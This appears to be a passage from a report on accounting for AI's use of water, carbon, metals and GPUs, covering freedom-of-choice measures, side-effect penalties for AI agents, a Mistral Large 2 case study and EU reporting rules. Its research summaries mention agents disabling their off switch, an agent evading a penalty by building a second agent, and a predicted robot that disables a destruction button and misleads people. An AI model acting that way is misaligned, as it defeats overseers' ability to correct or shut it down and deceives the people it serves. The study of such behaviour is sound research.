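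The UN group's 31 indicators follow this approach. They include measures of natural and produced capital, but a rise in one cannot cancel a fall in the other. The main gap for an account of AI is that the group found no indicators that fully measure how one country affects others, though it recommends developing them.

A dashboard also has drawbacks. The 2009 commission recognised that it lacks "the powerful attraction of a single headline figure" that made GDP so successful. And it can't show whether people are better off overall if some indicators improve while others get worse. The UN group wanted to add a few headline figures for this reason but could not agree on which ones.

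Fleurbaey (2026) argues in *On dashboards and indicators* that decision-makers who use a dashboard consistently have to weigh the indicators anyway. Suppose a regulator approves a data centre that brings 300 jobs and dries up 40 vegetable plots, but rejects one that brings 200 jobs and does the same damage. These decisions imply that the regulator values a plot at between 5 and 7.5 jobs. Stating the figure openly would let the gardeners dispute it.

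Fleurbaey would publish several summary figures, each with its own dashboard, because people disagree about what makes a society better off. Suppose a data centre raises a rich group's well-being from 90 to 110 and lowers that of an equally large poor group from 10 to 8. A utilitarian, who cares about the sum, sees the average rise from 50 to 59. Someone who gives priority to the poor could instead calculate the equal level of well-being that would be as good as the actual unequal one:

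W = (average of u¹⁻ᵖ)^(1 ÷ (1 − p))

Here u is each group's well-being and p (which must not equal 1 in this formula) measures how strongly the analyst dislikes inequality. With p at 2, W falls from 18 to about 15. Publishing both results shows that the disagreement is about fairness rather than facts.

### Decisions for which a capital total is enough

*Green National Accounts* shows that analysts can use a capital total to evaluate policies as well as whole economies. The total works best for small, reversible changes to things that have good substitutes and reasonably accurate prices, when the same people bear the losses and receive the gains.

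| Decision | Is a capital total enough? | What else the decision-maker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to use copper or aluminium cables | Usually, if prices include scarcity and pollution | A check on local harm from mining |
| Whether a government has reinvested its mining rent | Yes, for the country as a whole | Nothing, unless the question is who benefits |
| Whether to drain an aquifer that won't refill | No | The value of waiting and the distance to any threshold |
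| Whether to build a data centre for users elsewhere | No | Gains and losses for each group |
| How many GPUs an AI agent may book | No | What other customers could still do that week |

A fall in total capital can be informative even when a rise would show little. If the total falls even though the analyst has left out mostly losses, such as damage to water supplies and reduced access, including them would make the fall larger. The developer would then need to find savings or additional investment before claiming to have replaced what the system used.

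## Measuring lost options directly

When a capital total is not enough, an analyst can compare the set of things people can do now with the set they could do if the AI system were absent. Economists have studied how to rank such sets since the 1970s, and AI researchers have more recently built similar measures into simulated agents.

### Counting options

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. They started from three simple axioms:

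1. All sets with a single option are equal, because none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them ranks higher.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks sets by how many options they contain. By the first axiom, {a} and {b} are equal, so adding c to both makes {a, c} equal to {b, c}. {c} and {d} are also equal, so adding b to both makes {b, c} equal to {b, d}. Therefore {a, c} equals {b, d}, and the same steps work for any two pairs. By the second axiom, {a, b} ranks above {a}. Adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}, so a set of three options ranks above a set of two.

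Counting options gives absurd results when some of them are trivial. Suppose a data centre dries up a family's well, so they can no longer water their garden, but the data centre's owner gives them a chatbot with a choice of two voices. The family has lost one option and gained two, so by this rule it is freer. Amartya Sen objected that, under this rule, a choice among three terrible things offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend the rule themselves. They doubted the third axiom, because a red bus adds little for someone who can already take a blue bus, but a lot for someone who can only take the train.

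### Valuing the best choice

The economist David Kreps had proposed a different approach in 1979. People who don't know what they will want later have a reason to keep their options open. Kreps showed that, under certain axioms, they rank sets of options as if they used this formula:

value of a set = average, over the wants a person may turn out to have, of the value of the best option in the set

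Suppose next summer is equally likely to be dry or wet, and a family values its options as follows:

| Option | Value in a dry summer | Value in a wet summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watering the garden | 10 | 4 |
| Fishing in the pond | 2 | 8 |
| Choosing a chatbot's voice | 1 | 1 |

With all three options, the family would garden in a dry summer and fish in a wet one, so the set is worth (10 + 8) ÷ 2 = 9. Losing the pond would reduce this to 7, and losing the garden to 5. Losing the choice of voice would make no difference. Quasi-option value also depends on a choice being worth more when people can make it after learning what they need.

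The formula requires a list of future wants and a value for each option, and nobody has such a list for the people of 2076. It also considers only the best option. If the family would garden in any weather, the formula would show no loss from taking away everything else, even though they would have no choice left. Most measures for AI agents are closer to counting options, because their designers wanted measures that work without information about what people want.

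### A shared store of ten units

Suppose a store holds 10 units of water, and other people have three tasks that need 3, 6 and 9 units. An AI agent takes 2 units, leaving 8. The others could have done any one of the three tasks, but now they can do only one of the two smaller ones.

People may also want to do more than one task. With 10 units, they have five bundles to choose from: doing nothing, doing any one of the three tasks alone, or doing the 3-unit and 6-unit tasks together. With 8 units, they have three: doing nothing or doing either of the smaller tasks alone. The agent has taken a fifth of the water but removed two-fifths of the bundles. If it had taken only 1 unit, all five would have remained, so the whole loss comes from the second unit.

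Now suppose the store refills by one unit a day and has room for all of it. The loss then depends on how long the others can wait:

| Days they can wait | Units without the agent | Units with the agent | Bundles without the agent | Bundles with the agent | Bundles lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
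| 5 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 17 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

After one day, each task is possible again on its own. But a loss reappears on the second day, because without the agent there would have been enough water for both the 3-unit and the 9-unit tasks. It takes until the tenth day for all eight combinations to be possible with or without the agent. An analyst who checks only one date could choose one with no loss.

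The loss also depends on how the store refills and when people need the water. If the store never refills, the two bundles are lost permanently. If it can't hold more than 10 units and nobody needs water for two days, the agent uses only water that would have overflowed. If someone has to do the 9-unit task today, tomorrow's refill comes too late.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues tested baselines for AI agents and also compared ways of measuring how far the world has moved from the baseline. One is unreachability, which measures how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

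Relative reachability compares access to every possible state of the world. If the quickest way to reach a state takes n steps, its reachability is γⁿ, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually just below 1. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero.

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

We can apply this to the store by treating each of the eight combinations of tasks as a state and using a γ of 0.9 a day. The agent increases the wait before people can do the 3-unit and 9-unit tasks together from two days to four, so the reachability of that combination falls from 0.81 to 0.66. The average fall is about 0.07 over all eight combinations and about 0.03 over the three single tasks. The formula combines all the waiting times into one number, and γ determines how much a delay matters.

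In one simulation, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The quickest route traps the box permanently in a corner. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later but ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent restore the starting state exactly, so unreachability gave it no reason to avoid the corner. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

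### Penalising gains as well as losses

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of randomly generated goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty = λ × sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| ÷ sum of Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Qᵢ is the attainable utility of goal i, meaning how well the agent could achieve that goal if it acted optimally from then on. λ (lambda) sets the penalty's strength.

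Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. A version that planned ahead passed all five tests, while relative reachability failed those with the off switch and the vase. The method worked with as few as five random goals, none of which described the damage to avoid. Turner and colleagues attributed the better result to their choice of baseline and to penalising gains as well as losses, and they expected relative reachability to pass too with the same choices.

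Turner and colleagues penalised gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone gives the agent no reason to leave its off switch working. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to achieve almost any goal. When they tried penalising only losses, the agent disabled the switch.

The same rule has a bad effect if the abilities belong to other people. Suppose the agent repairs a leak, which adds 2 units to the full store. With 12 units, others can do the 3-unit and 9-unit tasks together, so they have six bundles instead of five. A penalty on every change would count the new bundle against the agent just like a lost one, and the agent might do better to leave the leak alone. Krakovna and colleagues also warned that penalising all changes could discourage desirable ones.

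A penalty on losses alone would allow the repair, but it would also let an agent collect passwords, money and computing power as long as nobody had lost anything yet. An operator could avoid both problems by penalising gains and losses in the agent's own abilities, but only losses in other people's. The agent could still get around the penalty on its own gains by building a second agent and letting it gain the power instead, as Naiff and Goel describe.

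Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They counted damage to green patterns unrelated to the agent's task as side effects. In a task where new cells appeared at random, an agent using the method with a single random goal earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. In another task it cut side effects by only a quarter, and in a third it earned less than the ordinary agent. With a strong enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

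### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used a reward instead of a penalty. When the agent finishes its task, it gets extra reward for how easily it could then complete another task chosen at random. If that task would take n steps from the current state and m steps from the baseline, then

extra reward = β × average over possible tasks of γ^max(n, m)

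β (beta) sets the importance of later tasks. Because the formula uses the larger of n and m, the agent gains nothing by making a later task easier than it would have been by default. This takes away its reason to snatch sushi from a diner just to keep tasks involving sushi possible. In a world without chance events, the formula gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

The table shows how often the agent interfered or caused side effects in an average run. The last two columns cover runs in which the agent collected coins in a room full of boxes and could wedge them against the walls.

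| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking a vase | Wedging one box | Wedging two boxes | Wedging three boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

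Krakovna and colleagues expected tasks with a single goal to cover most of the more complicated ones. For example, an agent that leaves two vases intact can later do a task that needs both. This works for vases because using one doesn't use up the other, but it fails for the store, where every single task is possible again after one day and people still lose a bundle on the second day. For a shared resource, the list of later tasks has to include combinations.

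### The agent's abilities and other people's

All these measures describe what the agent itself can still do. Suppose it carries its 2 units of water around without using them. It has lost almost no options because it could put the water back at any time, but the others can't make it return it. Similarly, an agent that books every free GPU in a region could release them at any time. Its own options have grown, but a nearby research group has lost a week of work.

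Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the example of an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around all day, long after it has stopped needing it. They reward the agent for the prospects it leaves to others:

total reward = a × the agent's own reward + sum over people of (cᵢ × the expected value to person i of the state the agent leaves behind)

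The weights a and cᵢ determine how much the agent cares about itself and about each person. In one variant, improvements on the starting state earn no reward, so only losses matter. Another counts only the person who ends up worst off. Even the losses-only variant lets an agent harm someone and then do them just enough good to make up for it. For example, if a villager lost a well and gained an equally valuable job, the formula would show no loss.

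This approach requires at least a guess about what people value. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, does not. It measures how much influence someone's actions have on what happens next:

empowerment = the highest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one thing by observing another. A person choosing among four doors has 2 bits of empowerment if the doors lead to four different rooms, and zero if they all lead to the same room. Like counting, empowerment depends on how many outcomes people can bring about, not on which ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase without changing anyone's empowerment.

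In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a version of empowerment to study bystanders. They trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over a small grid, then measured how much less influence a bystander had than with a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

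These percentages don't measure how often real assistants harm bystanders, because Yang and colleagues designed the grids to expose the problem. The simulated bystanders also couldn't adapt to what the assistant did. But the method can detect a loss that reachability leaves out. If an agent waters a family's garden whenever it chooses, the garden still gets watered, but the family can no longer influence the watering.

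### Making human power the objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) based an agent's whole objective on other people's options. In their test, a locked door separated a simulated person from a place they wanted to reach, and the robot didn't know which place that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The test involved only one person, so it could not show how the robot would handle people with competing goals.

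Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu did. Let C be the probability that a person attains a goal if they try, reduced if it takes a long time. With the setting the two researchers favour,

effective options X = sum of C² over all possible goals

power = log₂ X, in bits

Squaring C favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible outcomes, each attainable half the time, has X = 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits.

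When every goal is certain, X is the number of goals. One of the axioms requires the measure to treat all goals alike, so trivial options are a problem here too. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could give more weight to some goals as it learns what people want, which would bring the measure closer to Kreps's.

The 2026 paper also predicts how a robot with this objective would behave. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and it would avoid offering so many choices that people made mistakes. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. These predictions come from simple models and informal reasoning, and the paper leaves testing to a companion paper. An analyst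 can still use the formula to measure losses without telling any agent to maximise the result.

### Comparing people who lose and gain

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the fewest options. With the setting they chose in 2025, it becomes

total power = −log₂ (sum over people of 1 ÷ X)

Suppose a villager has two options and loses one, so that 1 ÷ X rises from 0.5 to 1. A gain to one neighbour who also has two options cannot offset this, because that neighbour's 1 ÷ X always falls by less than 0.5. But if two such neighbours each go from two options to five, their values fall by 0.3 each, or 0.6 altogether, and total power rises even though the villager has no choice left. A stricter setting, which uses 1 ÷ X², raises the number of neighbours needed from two to four. No experiment can settle which setting is right, because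 that depends on how much one person should lose for the benefit of others.

Two sets of options can also be the same size but differ greatly in value. A student choosing between two universities and a villager choosing between two distant wells each have 1 bit of power. Sen's capability approach would distinguish them, but only after someone has judged which abilities matter.

People may also be unable to use their options at the same time. Suppose the store holds 10 units of water, a farmer needs 6, and a laundry needs 9. Either could take what they need, but not both. Heitzig and Potham allow for this by averaging over what other people might want. If the farmer and the laundry are each equally likely to want water or nothing, and a coin toss decides who goes first, each has a 75% chance of getting water when they want it. Doing nothing also counts as a goal, so each has 1 + 0.75² ≈ 1.56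 effective options.

If the agent takes 2 units, the farmer is certain to get water and the laundry can't get enough. The farmer then has two effective options and the laundry has one. The farmer gains because a competitor has dropped out, but total power still falls from −0.36 to −0.58 bits because the formula gives more weight to the laundry's loss than to the farmer's gain.

### Choosing the goals

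The result of any such count depends on how finely the analyst describes the options. A family that can either water its garden or leave it dry has two options, or 1 bit of power. If the analyst lists forty crops separately, the same family has 41 options and more than 5 bits. A developer could make its users' gains look large by listing everything they can ask a chatbot while describing the neighbours' losses in one line. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that a convenient choice of goals or level of detail could lead to wishful thinking.

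Weights would reduce this problem, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning them from people's feedback, which later generations can't give. Randomly generated goals don't depend on feedback, and they worked in the small grids because breaking things gets in the way of many goals at once. They are less suitable for an aquifer, where drinking water matters far more than most other uses.

Heitzig and Potham also expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human. In their formula, every additional person adds a positive amount to the sum of 1 ÷ X, so total power falls as the population grows, even if everyone has as many options as before. An analyst comparing 2026 with 2076 would therefore need to use the same population for both years, or report the number of people at each level of power.

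### From small grids to an economy

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a thousand states needs about a million comparisons. The exact future-task method ran out of memory with three boxes, and the neural network that replaced it still let the agent cause about one side effect per run. The exact methods can't be applied to an economy, because nobody can list all its states. The experiments are more useful for showing how a badly chosen formula goes wrong than for providing numbers for an account.

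Krakovna and colleagues suggest checking a set of representative states instead of all of them. An analyst could likewise check a short list of uses that people care about. Twenty tasks can form more than a million combinations, which is too many to check, but most of them interest no one. For a village well, the analyst could ask residents which uses they need at the same time in a dry August, then work out whether the remaining water is enough for all of them.

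## Assembling, reporting and checking a complete account

Mistral Large 2 is a useful test case because few commercial developers have published figures for carbon, water and metals together. The table lists the published totals alongside the kinds of loss that the resource use probably caused. Mistral AI published only the amounts, so the other columns are inferences.

| | Amount | Kind of loss | Who bears it | Substitutes | Horizon | Confidence |
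| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 20,400 tonnes | Sink filled | People everywhere, mostly in the future | None for a stable climate | Centuries | Fair for the amount, low for the harm |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | Competition for a flow, or depletion of an aquifer | People near the data centres, power stations and factories | Depend on the place | A season to centuries | Low |
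| Minerals and metals | 660 kg Sb eq | Depletion, less whatever recyclers recover | Later manufacturers and their customers | Fair for gold, poor for copper | Decades to centuries | Low |
| Occupied hardware | Not published | Occupation | Other customers for GPUs and memory chips | Older chips, or waiting | Weeks to years | None |

The totals may include some answers to users, so the account covers the model up to January 2025, not its training alone.

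An analyst can try to fill in the last row by scaling up from Moshi, which took 3.26 million GPU-hours. At Moshi's rate of metal depletion per GPU-hour, Mistral Large 2's 660 kg Sb eq would correspond to about 260 million GPU-hours. At the rate of carbon emissions Moshi would have had on Poland's grid, Mistral Large 2's 20,400 tonnes would correspond to only 20 million GPU-hours. The higher figure would mean 20,000 GPUs running non-stop for 18 months, which seems too many, and the two studies may have used different depletion factors. The two estimates differ thirteenfold, which is too wide a range to work out how long other customers had to wait.

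### Putting a price on the carbon

Carbon is the only row an analyst can price from the published data. The first two values below are for 2025 and come from the DICE-AI study by Ye and colleagues.

| Value per tonne | What it represents | Value of 20,400 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $61 | Damage, if AI adds modestly to growth | $1.2 million |
| $84 | Damage, in the standard model | $1.7 million |
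| $190 | Damage, by the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate | $3.9 million |
| €256 | What avoiding a tonne is worth under French climate targets | €5.2 million |

The $61 figure is lower than the $84 one because Ye and colleagues assume that AI will help people adapt to a warmer climate. Without that assumption, it rises to $83. A developer who uses $61 has therefore already counted the benefit that AI as a whole may bring to adaptation, and shouldn't list it again elsewhere in the account.

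The agency's $190 is a peer-reviewed figure from 2023, in 2020 dollars, for carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. Resources for the Future's *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that at least 15 American states had used such estimates by early 2026. The French figure comes from de La Brosse's *Climat, une tonne de CO2 évitée rapporte 256€ à la société* (2025). The experts who set it aligned it with the country's emission targets, as OFCE (2025), a French economic research centre, explains, so it suits an account that treats the atmosphere as a budget. The $190 is the best of the four figures for estimating harm.

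### What Mistral AI would have to release

The value of the water depends on where it came from. With carbon priced at $190 a tonne, the water would be a larger loss than the carbon if it were worth more than about $14 per cubic metre on average. Water from a river in flood is very unlikely to be worth that much, but water from a village's last well quite possibly is. To price this row, an analyst needs the amount taken from each river basin in each month, with groundwater listed separately.

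Even the order of magnitude of the metals' user cost is uncertain. If the whole score came from gold, at the factor Mistral AI stated, the user cost at 3% would be about €1.2 million. If that factor is a misprint and the calculation used the updated table, the user cost would be about €2,000. Mistral AI could settle this by publishing the factor table, the weight of each metal and the share it expects recyclers to recover. For the hardware, it would have to publish the GPU-hours it booked, including idle ones, with dates and regions.

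Mistral AI may not have all of this information. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, the consultancy's own account of the study, attributes the gaps to limited manufacturing data and calls on companies such as Nvidia to be more open. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the work, which gives some assurance about the calculations, but readers can't repeat them from the published summary. Mistral AI promised to make the results available through a database run by ADEME.

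### What the reporting rules leave out

| Rule | Who follows it | What it covers | Main omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 14040 and 14044 | Anyone, voluntarily | How to carry out and review a life cycle assessment | A fixed choice of factors; who loses what |
| GHG Protocol Product Standard | Anyone, voluntarily | Greenhouse gases over a product's life | Water, metals and occupied hardware |
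| AFNOR SPEC 2314 | Anyone, voluntarily | Seven phases of an AI system's life and six indicators | Occupied hardware; who loses what |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU | Energy | Water, metals and publication |

ISO 14040 sets out the principles of life cycle assessment and ISO 14044 the detailed requirements. Analysts must state their goal and scope, draw up the inventory, assess the impacts and interpret the results. But they may choose their own impact methods, so one study's depletion factors can be many times larger than another's even when both comply. A company that wants to claim publicly that its product is better than a competitor's must have a panel review the study.

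The GHG Protocol Product Standard covers only greenhouse gases. Mistral AI recommends that future studies following the standard use the local grid's emissions and include all significant manufacturing. This would stop a developer from reporting only the electricity its GPUs use.

AFNOR, the French standards body, designed SPEC 2314 for AI. According to Léobet and colleagues, its seven phases run from collecting data to the end of the system's life, and its six indicators are climate change, depletion of minerals and metals, water, ocean acidification, fine particles and ionising radiation. Assessors still have a lot of freedom in how they apply it. Léobet and colleagues' study of Lucie covered only the phases up to validation and left out the last three indicators, which they judged marginal. The study had not yet had a full review to ISO standards.

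A convention can also leave out a gain. The supercomputer that trained Lucie supplies about 6,500 megawatt-hours of waste heat a year to a district heating network, enough for around 1,500 new homes. Léobet and colleagues reported this heat separately because the greenhouse gas method they used gives no credit for it. An account of lost options should also report it separately, since those households need less heat from other sources.

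The EU AI Act is the only one of the four with legal force. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text after the July 2026 changes. Providers who put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document its "known or estimated energy consumption". If they don't know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing they used. They have to hand over the documentation only when the authorities ask for it, and the authorities must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to other technical information but not to the energy figure, so a software firm choosing between two models has no right under these provisions to know which uses less energy.

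The duty doesn't apply to openly released models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Lucie is probably exempt, although its developers published far more than the Act requires.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

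It is less clear how strictly the energy duty applies. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, complained that the code excuses missing energy data when the law doesn't (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission held that it could only judge the code as a whole (European Ombudsman 2026, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman 2026, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*), but this does not bind the Commission.

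Better rules may follow, since the Act lets the Commission prescribe how providers measure energy. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes preparations for a common method and possibly a label for AI models. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the Commission has also approved ratings for data centres, subject to a two-month comment period for the Parliament and Council. The ratings would cover water as well as energy, but they apply to whole sites, and one site may run hundreds of models.

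### Decisions an account can support

A government can use an account to charge a price, require compensating investment, set a limit or refuse the use.

A price suits losses that are spread widely and build up from many small uses, such as those from carbon emissions. A charge of $190 a tonne would add about 0.02 cents to a 400-token answer from Le Chat, so users would hardly notice. But the developer of a project like Moshi would save about $570,000 by running it in Sweden instead of Poland. With a price in place, the government wouldn't have to judge which uses of AI are worthwhile.

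The charge should account for what power stations already pay. The British Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) distinguishes the price of emission permits from the full cost of a tonne to society. If the permit price is already in the electricity bill, the government should charge only the difference. France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* (2025) warns against reading the French value as a recommended tax, since governments can combine taxes with other policies.

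When a good substitute exists, the government can require the developer to replace what the system used instead of paying a charge, which wouldn't restore anyone's water. The replacement would have to serve the same people for as long as the loss lasts. For example, Mistral AI might pay to repair pipes that leak 281,000 cubic metres in the same river basins, but someone would have to check that the water companies weren't about to repair them anyway.

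Near a threshold, a fixed limit is safer than a price, because nobody knows in advance how much users will pay to continue. Weitzman made the general argument in 1974: a limit works better when damage rises steeply compared with the cost of cutting back. Suppose an aquifer holds 7 million cubic metres and the wells will fail somewhere between 5 and 6 million. Rain adds 200,000 a year, and households and farms use 180,000. If the government protects the first 6 million, a data centre that will run for 20 years can have the spare 20,000 a year plus a twentieth of the remaining million:

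20,000 + 1,000,000 ÷ 20 = 70,000 cubic metres a year

The protected 6 million is an example of a safe minimum standard, which the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1952. In a later version by Richard Bishop, society keeps the minimum unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably high. The developer therefore has to show that leaving the water in the ground would cost too much, and villagers no longer have to show that their water is worth more than the data centre. But "unacceptably high" has no definition, so the decision remains political. The operator of an AI agent can apply the same idea by always leaving a set number of GPUs free for other customers.

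The case for refusal is strongest when a use would break the minimum, nothing could replace what people lose and the developer has another way to do the work. But refusal also takes options from the system's users and may send the data centre to a country with weaker rules, so the government should refuse only what causes the loss. For example, if dry cooling would work, the government can deny the pumping permit and still approve the building.

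A government should decide which uses to refuse or limit before it sets prices. Otherwise a rich developer could buy the last of a village's water. For Mistral Large 2, the published data would support a carbon charge but not any decision about water, because outsiders don't know which rivers and aquifers the water came from.

### Checks for a reviewer

If two monetary amounts in an account depend on the same cubic metre of water, the account may be counting one loss twice. The scarcity rent on groundwater already reflects what later users could have done with it, so an account that charges the rent and also adds farmers' lost harvests is double counting. For gas, both the scarcity rent and the carbon damage belong in the account, because the rent covers fuel that later users can't burn and the carbon damage covers the harm from burning it.

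The reviewer should ask for yearly totals, because figures per query, without the number of queries, don't show whether a rebound in use is pushing up the total. Similarly, a figure per 400 tokens stays the same if answers become ten times as long. Model size also matters, since Mistral AI found that impacts per token are roughly proportional to it.

If a reported footprint falls sharply while metered electricity use stays the same, the baseline has probably changed. Mistral AI based its footprint on the emissions of local grids. If its next report used contracts for clean power instead, reshuffling those contracts could remove many of the 20,400 tonnes on paper without reducing actual emissions. Carbone 4 itself says that the accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. A developer that changes its method should recalculate earlier years with the new one.

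A good result for one resource can hide a bad result for another when the headline covers only the first and figures for the others are missing or come from different sites or years. Under the AI Act's duty to document energy use, a company could easily switch from dry to evaporative cooling, document the lower energy use and omit the extra water use. Every row of the account should cover the same sites and period.

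The reviewer can check compensation by comparing the date it runs out with the date the loss ends. Suppose a developer permanently dries up a well and pays for ten years of water deliveries, at €10 a month for each household. At 3% interest, ten years of deliveries cost about €1,000 per household in today's money. A fund that paid for deliveries forever would need €4,000 per household.
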